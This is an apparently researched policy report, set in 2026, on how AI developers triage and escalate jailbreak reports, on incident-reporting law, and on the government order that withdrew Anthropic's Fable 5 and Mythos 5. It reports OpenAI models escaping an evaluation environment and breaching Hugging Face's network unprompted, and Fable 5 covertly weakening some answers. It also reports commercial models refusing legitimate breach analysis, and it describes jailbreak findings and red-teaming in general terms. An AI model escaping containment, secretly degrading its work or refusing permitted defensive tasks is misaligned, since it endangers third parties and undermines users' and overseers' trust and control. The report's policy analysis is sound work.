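| Notice to government | In a monthly summary | By phone within two hours |
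| Notice to others | Tell the router's maker about the flaw | Warn other developers the same day |
| Testing the fix | The developer's own staff | Government and outside testers, before the developer lifts any restrictions |

If somebody posts the paragraph online, discoverability rises from 1 to 3 and the total reaches 12, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer should call the duty officer again, because any criminal can now find and use a weakness that had been secret.

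The Forum's member companies share information about threats through a channel that would be the natural way to warn other developers. The Forum's executive director lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six members. SpaceXAI isn't among them, so a developer would have to warn it separately.

### What the scores leave to judgement

Adding up scores can hide the worst case. For example, a jailbreak could reveal an unknown flaw in software that runs on half the world's servers, yet work on only one target and take an expert with special access to find and use. It would score 3 for capability gain and 0 for everything else, the same total as the router story. Anthropic lets raters raise the level for this reason. They can also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one. These exceptions are sensible, but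 they leave the most important decisions to raters' judgment rather than the total score.

Raters also have to decide what counts as an existing tool. The Forum's comparison includes other language models with fewer safeguards, so one careless developer can lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) suggests this effect could be large. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. If a criminal can already get a piece of malware from Grok using a $58 jailbreak, getting the same malware from Fable adds little. It is fair to use this comparison to decide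 which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor reason to leave one unfixed.

Whether a jailbreak counts as "universal" also depends on the definition. FAR.AI requires it to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6, while the UK AI Security Institute found several. These results don't contradict each other, because the Institute had inside information about OpenAI's safeguards and FAR.AI used a basic set of attacks. A rater scoring discoverability therefore has to decide which kind of attacker to assume.

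Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the criteria ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak could embarrass a shop if used on its customer service chatbot, or shut down a company if used on an agent that controls its servers. The criteria also leave out whether anyone is using the jailbreak, which should probably affect the response more than any of the four scores.

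If officials treat a jailbreak score as an automatic trigger, they could repeat a mistake from software security. For years, US agencies set patching deadlines using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a method based partly on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

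Finally, developers grade the jailbreaks found in their own models. A company that has advertised its safeguards has an obvious incentive to call a universal jailbreak narrow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publishing how often the company overrules that expert. Resilient Cyber would put a body such as OWASP, a security non-profit, in charge of the whole standard. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project, but is right that companies shouldn't control the standard used to judge their products.

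### What the law requires

Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents now exist in the US and Europe, but they mostly start after somebody has been hurt.

| Rule | Events that count | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another suitable safety agency |
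| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A list close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

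Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor could check an escalation channel fairly easily by choosing 20 old reports and comparing when the company received each one, reproduced it and told somebody.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and following the voluntary EU code is one way to show compliance. Under the code, the time limit for reporting runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, offers a sample safety framework, based mainly on the code, that companies can freely adapt as a starting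 point.

None of these rules clearly covers the universal paragraph when the researcher first reports it, because nobody has died, no weights have gone missing and no power station has failed. The developer could fix the flaw without telling any regulator, even though the paragraph would have let any customer use the model for hacking.

A company may not have to report even a successful attack. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain specified ways. A cyberattack is one of them, but only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used the model to write an exploit and then personally shut down a chain of hospitals, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. If the hospitals were in Europe, the EU's two-day deadline would probably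 apply, because it depends on the disruption, regardless of whether a person or the model carried out the attack.

So the statutory deadlines are a backstop. A jailbreak can spread in hours, and a developer that waits for a deadline before contacting anyone will be far too late. It should agree with officials in advance on a lower threshold for alerting them. It should also keep one timestamped record of the facts and use it for every report, so that what it tells California on day 15 does not contradict what it told the EU on day 2.

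### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

Software flaws that AI models find go to a separate clearinghouse, which the June executive order assigned to the Treasury. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the text quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

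Besides coordinating searches and patching priorities, the clearinghouse is meant to confirm that reported flaws are real and help get patches to those who need them, according to Steptoe, another law firm. Companies that maintain open-source software also take part, which matters because many other products use their code. CyberScoop reported that Gold Eagle was already receiving information about flaws and prioritising patches when the White House announced it.

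Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, while an escalation channel handles flaws in a model's safeguards. One report can involve both. In the router example, the spy story goes to the developer's safeguards team, and the password flaw goes to the router's maker and perhaps to Gold Eagle. Sending the story to the Treasury would achieve little, but if the AI company kept the flaw to itself, every owner of that router would remain exposed. Anthropic has promised both to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify officials about jailbreaks, so it will need to keep the two kinds of report separate.

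Confirming flaws centrally could prevent much wasted work, since volunteers who maintain free software often can't tell which of the many machine-written reports they receive are real. But the government built Gold Eagle from its existing powers and resources, and somebody still has to write each patch. The clearinghouse can tell overworked maintainers which flaw to fix first, but another programmer would help them more.

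Spies may also try to steal a list of unpatched flaws. American intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it, and the order gives the head of the NSA an advisory role in the clearinghouse. The government says that disclosing a new flaw is nearly always in the national interest. A company would still be wise to tell the software's maker at the same time as Gold Eagle, so that no agency can delay the fix. Mayer Brown (2026) wrote two weeks after the launch that important questions for companies remained open.

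### Reporting too early, too late or to an agency that can punish

If a developer reports every claimed jailbreak, officials will soon start to ignore its reports. If it receives 400 submissions a month and only four are serious, forwarding them all means that 99% of its warnings concern nothing serious. Early reports can also mislead. An official who hears "the model wrote an exploit" may reasonably imagine an attack on a bank, even if a small, inexpensive model could write the same exploit. The developer can avoid much of this risk by waiting until an engineer has reproduced the jailbreak and tried the task on two or three public models, which usually takes only hours.

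Late reports do more damage than false alarms. Officials can't warn hospitals or banks about a safeguard failure they haven't heard of, and if they first learn of it from a competitor or a journalist, they also have to wonder what else the company has kept from them. Developers should therefore accept some false alarms about broad jailbreaks, provided they quickly correct any notice that turns out to be wrong.

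It is much harder for a company to be candid with an agency that can take its product off the market. CAISI, which tests the safeguards, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. By the time the department lifted its controls, Anthropic had committed to telling the government about malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the department reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

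Anthropic could thus lose its model whether it hides a jailbreak or reports one. It still has good reason to report, since hiding a jailbreak would break a direct promise and probably wouldn't work for long. A developer that has made no such promise may decide to stay quiet. Its lawyers may even prefer that nobody write the problem down because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, a written record can help people who later sue the company for negligence.

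The United States found a partial answer to this in aviation in the 1970s. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Pilots have sent in more than a million reports, many about near misses that the regulator would never have heard of otherwise.

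Jailbreaks don't fit this scheme perfectly. Only a few companies make frontier models, so removing a company's name from a report wouldn't hide who sent it, and the government can't promise to ignore a jailbreak that criminals are using against hospitals. But it could promise in writing that a prompt and honest report won't by itself lead to a penalty. It could also limit any emergency restriction to the ability the jailbreak unlocks, and lift the restriction once independent testers have failed to break the fix. California has taken a smaller step in this direction by exempting incident reports from its public records law, so reporting to the state doesn't automatically give journalists and rivals the details.

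## Responding to an order to withdraw a model

A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off for everyone, so a government can force it to. The US government first did this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut down both models worldwide.

| Date in 2026 | Event (Washington time) |
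|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
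| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 back for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### How a phone call led to an order

Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of its safeguards. They promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models.

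Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described much less warning, saying the 1 pm call mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.

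The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, called a "deemed export". Anthropic would therefore have had to distinguish a German student in Boston from her American flatmate, even if they shared an internet connection. It also had to cut off its own foreign employees.

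Anthropic's other models stayed available. But Axios' *Scoop* reported that Fable 5 froze mid-task for developers who were using it for automated work, and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit for one. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and runs the firm Luta Security. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. She considers what the model did to be ordinary defensive work, and says no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

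In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight of those models could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method might make possible, because a more determined attacker could have tried it on harder targets.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said nobody could use the method to give Fable the entire Linux kernel and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

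Stamos also led an open letter, signed by more than 100 security leaders, asking the government to lift the order. The signatures are weak evidence about Amazon's finding, since Moussouris mentions that her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their complaint that the order took good tools away from defenders doesn't depend on that finding. But according to SC Media, the letter also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and officials could reasonably have believed it.

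### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He argued that a way round the barrier between a consumer product and a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

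Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that Anthropic at first refused to do anything because "this is not a real issue". It also cites a source close to Anthropic, who denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts may be fair. Anthropic kept Fable 5 online past the 90-minute deadline and argued that the finding was minor, but it may still have been willing to work on a fix.

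Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before the launch. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. The administration threatened export controls over the episode, and the National Security Agency was pressing for them before Fable 5 came out.

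This history helps explain why the order barred foreigners. That restriction makes much more sense as a way to keep foreign spies from getting Mythos through one of Anthropic's partners than as a response to the jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. The jailbreak of Fable's safeguards also made Mythos 5 no more dangerous, since its users already worked without the cybersecurity safeguards. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says that officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak. If such access was a large part of their concern, Anthropic spent the afternoon addressing a different problem.

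The best argument for acting quickly is that a pause can be lifted later, but a successful attack on a hospital can't be undone. That would justify switching off the disputed ability for a few days while CAISI tested it, but it is a much weaker reason to take Mythos 5 away from the people using it to protect important software.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because all developers' safeguards have such weaknesses. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

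### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write privately to one company and tell it that it now needs a licence to export something. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law allowed BIS to use one here, and finds several problems:

- The regulation that Commerce cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere.
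- A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. A Fable user sends text and receives text, and never sees the model's weights or source code.
- BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can copy some of its abilities, a technique called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

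The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments happen elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. S&P Global (2026) also reported his view that this kind of letter needs no review by other agencies.

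The law still doesn't settle whether a conversation with a model is an export. In November, BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, although it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That rule concerns hardware, so it doesn't answer the question. The rule also removed a Biden-era control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A developer therefore can't look up its model on a public list, and any new order could again arrive as a private letter.

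A developer ordered to withdraw a model should normally comply first and challenge the order afterwards, unless it requires something plainly illegal. Executives who refuse could face criminal charges while a court decides whether the order is lawful, even if they turn out to be right. Anthropic complied with such an order within five hours.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to meet Commerce officials on 15 June, but by the next day the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

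Officials eventually accepted less than they had demanded. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This summary of CAISI's opinion is probably accurate, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and could easily have contradicted Anthropic. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong too, it is harder to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline for more than two weeks.

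Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Approving whole organisations removed the need to check each user's nationality. The list contained over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

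Foreign partners had to wait longer. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the cooperation needed in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash. Banks in Frankfurt and New York often run the same software, so finding a flaw at one can help protect both.

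Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He listed three undertakings in his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, while Anthropic announced four commitments. The two lists overlap, but the differences in wording could matter later.

| Subject | Anthropic's commitment | Undertaking in the Commerce letter |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help evaluators | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models |
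| Sharing information | Tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes | Detect and address security risks proactively, and report any malicious activity |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research | None listed |
| Common standard | Work with government and competitors towards a voluntary standard for all frontier developers | Covered only by the general promise to work on standards |

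Anthropic promised to report "significant" problems, but the Commerce letter refers to "any malicious activity". Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so taking that phrase literally would flood officials with reports of petty fraud. Anthropic should get Commerce to agree to a narrower meaning in writing, because a broken commitment is one of the two grounds on which Commerce can reimpose the controls. The other ground, that "circumstances change", is so broad that Anthropic could have to withdraw the model even if it kept every promise.

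Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). This is hard to reconcile with what the White House said about GPT-5.6 a week later, that developers need no permission to release a model.

### Congress asks for rules

In a letter on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick how the decision had been made. They asked when officials first told Anthropic they were worried, and through what channel. They also asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause and shown Anthropic the evidence, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested those models against the same standard.

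Five Democratic senators sent nine broader questions to six senior officials on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for public standards, the legal authority for any restriction, and the names of the agencies responsible. They also asked what notice a company would get, how it could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability too dangerous to release.

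The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. They worried mainly that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available next week will choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, which is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Better evidence is that some companies replaced Fable 5 with Chinese models in June, though nobody has shown how many kept those models after Fable 5 returned.

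The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, and the government doesn't appear to have published one. Kessler's July testimony is the closest to an official explanation. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but also said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. In September, Lutnick said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked." Another developer couldn't tell from this what it would have to do to keep its own model on sale.

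### What an earlier channel could have settled

Anthropic knew about Amazon's finding before the Treasury Secretary did. The government learned of the problem from an executive during a call about something else. If both companies had agreed to report serious jailbreaks to the same duty officer, the government could have received Amazon's concern and Anthropic's response together.

Some of the technical dispute could also have ended within hours. Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could do the same thing, but didn't publish its full comparison until 30 June. Running one exploit demonstration through eight models takes less than a day. A CAISI engineer could have repeated the tests that night, and a shared severity scale would have given both sides a way to discuss the results. Officials might still have been worried, but the dispute would have been about what the method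 could do on harder targets, which CAISI could also have tested.

A good channel would also have carried information from officials to the developer. Officials seem to have had at least two worries, and these call for different remedies. A developer can respond to the jailbreak by blocking the technique, and to the possible diversion of Mythos to China by removing a partner. Some of the evidence may have been classified, so a developer should have a few technical staff with security clearances who can see it at short notice.

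The two sides could also have agreed on temporary measures in advance. Anthropic had 90 minutes and no prepared options, so it could only take down its best product or refuse. If it had been able to offer to block all vulnerability work in Fable 5 for 72 hours, officials could reasonably have accepted.

### What a developer needs ready

A company can best prepare by finding out which customers could keep a model if an order barred others. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted organisations, so it could have asked each one beforehand where its users were and whether it could limit access to US citizens and permanent residents. American defence contractors already limit access this way for other controlled technology. Some of Anthropic's American partners might then have kept Mythos 5 instead of losing it for two weeks.

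Doing the same for Fable 5's consumers would be a mistake. Collecting proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of people would create an enormous store of sensitive documents for an order that may never come. A developer could reasonably limit such records to business customers that ask for guaranteed access, and accept that everyone else would have to use a weaker model for a while if an order came.

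A company also needs to work out which of its own employees an order would bar from using a model. Many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees needed the models for their work, and the order barred those who weren't citizens or permanent residents from using them. Every team that would run, repair or restore a model should therefore have enough people who could legally keep working on it.

A developer also needs separate switches for each ability, product, customer group, country and reseller. Fable 5 already passed blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic had most of what it needed to send a much wider range of requests there temporarily. Rerouting them wouldn't have satisfied the order, which covered the whole model, but Anthropic could have offered it that morning. Developers need to test the switches regularly, including with the cloud resellers, because an untested switch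 may fail or cut off the wrong customers.

Customers with long-running tasks need a way to save their work before a shutdown. If they have agreed in advance, the developer can move those tasks to an older model. It shouldn't do so without telling them, since a weaker model that takes over halfway through rewriting a payment system could make expensive mistakes.

The developer can write most of its customer notice before anything goes wrong. The notice should cover:

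- which models and products have stopped, and which still work
- what has happened to unfinished tasks and stored data
- which model to use instead, and what it does less well
- whether the customer will still have to pay
- when the next update will come, even if there is no news

Contracts need similar attention. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension is longer than the brief outages that usually earn a customer a credit, but shorter than the failures that let the customer end the contract. It suggests remedies that increase as a suspension continues, starting with notice and lower fees, then help with moving to another provider, and finally a right to leave. It also recommends that developers promise to tell customers about any threatened export controls. Such a promise would have been awkward for Anthropic, which officials had threatened with controls a couple of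 weeks before the order, but a hospital group deciding whether to build its systems around Fable 5 would have wanted to know about the threat.

Finally, the developer needs a technical file that an official can understand in ten minutes and an engineer can check in a day. It should contain the original report, the jailbreak's success rate, results from weaker models and a proposed temporary fix. It should also record who in government reviewed the release and what they agreed to. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to launch Fable 5, while a source close to the company told Axios only that the government hadn't objected. A dated email from a named official would have been much stronger evidence than either account.

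In its two June announcements, Anthropic didn't say whether anyone outside Amazon had used the technique, even though it was keeping 30 days of Fable 5 traffic partly to investigate jailbreaks. Searching that traffic would have been difficult because the requests looked like ordinary programming, but even a rough answer would have helped officials judge how urgent the problem was.

### What no channel could have prevented

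Anthropic had channels to the government, including its CAISI agreement and its work with officials on the executive order. It had also told the government about the launch several times, but Commerce still acted. The National Security Agency already wanted controls before Amazon tested Fable 5, so even a perfect answer to Amazon's report might only have delayed the controls.

Anthropic also had few allies in the administration when it needed people to believe its engineers, because it had spent months fighting the Pentagon over whether the military could use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks and a White House official both said that dispute had nothing to do with the export controls, which may be true of the decision itself. A federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's measures against the company in August, but that was months after the fight began, too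 long for a developer with a model offline to wait.

Personal relations were easier to repair. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke several times with Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, and Axios credits him with repairing the relationship. Lutnick addressed the 30 June letter to Brown instead of Amodei. A developer whose chief executive is on bad terms with the government should have someone else whom officials already know and are willing to call. It should introduce that person well before a launch, because 90 minutes is too little time to build much trust.

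## What the measures cost customers, and how to lower the cost

Losing Fable 5 for 18 days was a major disruption for customers, but a rare one. Most of the burden of vetting and safeguards comes from smaller problems, such as a model declining harmless work or an application taking up an afternoon.

| Cost | Who bears most of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmless work | Security staff, biologists, programmers | Fable 5 hands a debugging request to an older model |
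| Delay | People with urgent work | GPT-5.6 pauses an answer while a larger model checks the conversation |
| Lost privacy | Banks, hospitals, law firms | Anthropic keeps 30 days of conversations |
| Exclusion | Small firms and foreign users | Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations |
| Sudden loss of service | Businesses built around one model | Fable 5 stops in the middle of a task |

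Some of these measures create more work for customers than they appear to. Businesses told Anthropic that if they let one more vendor hold sensitive data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. A bank can give that work to its compliance department, but in a five-person security firm the founder probably has to do it.

Foreign customers also face a risk of being cut off that American customers mostly don't. *Dependence Day?* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the June order, calls the order a significant step towards making it normal to cut people off from foreign services. A French hospital, for example, has to plan for another cutoff even if one never happens.

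### The safety margin and the older model behind it

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin catches some harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also makes weak jailbreaks less dangerous, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier only gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got no further than this margin in June.

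Anthropic could have blocked fewer harmless requests if it had launched the model later. It blocked almost everything in biology, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The delay would have affected all users, including the many who never ask about biology.

Fable 5 notifies users when it falls back to Opus 4.8, an older model that can handle most ordinary programming well, so they lose much less than they would from a refusal. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is an average across all users. At a rate just below 5%, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day would see a fallback about every other day, while someone who writes marketing copy might never see one.

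A small independent test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests how uneven the burden was. It gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
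| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions are too few for a precise rate, but the classifier was probably blocking at least 80% of school biology questions. In the test, a block in Claude Code also produced an error message instead of an answer from the older model, and one such error could stop a long automated job.

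Users can live with a visible limit much more easily than a hidden one. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected only 0.03% of traffic, but users who might be getting deliberately weakened answers had to doubt the good ones too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage", and that a day after the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

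False positives rose again in July, when Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic's safeguards now disrupt customers' work much less. In August, the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that second reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the public look for vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show that the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes on the requests it still covers.

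The same release includes a rare measurement of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the public version with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%, completing about one-twelfth fewer tasks. The gap is large enough for programmers to notice, though some of it may be due to chance, and most customers' work probably involves security less often than a coding benchmark does.

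### The Hugging Face breach

Blocking customers' work does the most harm in an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset caused one of the company's machines to run the attacker's code. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack.

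Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted to use AI models to analyze it. Its staff first tried models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved pasting in large amounts of real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. They ran the model on the company's own servers, so the stolen credentials in the log didn't leave its network.

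According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later said that it had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) says the incident happened during a model evaluation, and the August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff says the models escaped their testing environment and broke into the other company's network without being told to. There was no customer account to vet or review, so in this case the safeguards on commercial models hindered only the defender.

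David Sacks said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models do without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, but he is right about what an incident responder needs.

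The breach is weaker evidence for removing the safeguards. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A classifier that accepts attack code from anyone who claims to be investigating a breach will also accept it from criminals, and the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 made this kind of claim. The developer needs to verify that the request comes from Hugging Face's security team, which is far easier to do before an attack than during one.

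Other defenders have had the same trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. The paper came out in March, so the problem is older than Fable 5. It also warns that refusals are worse for automated agents, which can't ask a person to clarify a request mid-task.

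Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers before an incident. This is good advice for a company with engineers and suitable hardware, but a rural hospital has neither and depends on whatever help it can get from a hosted model.

### Whether customers left

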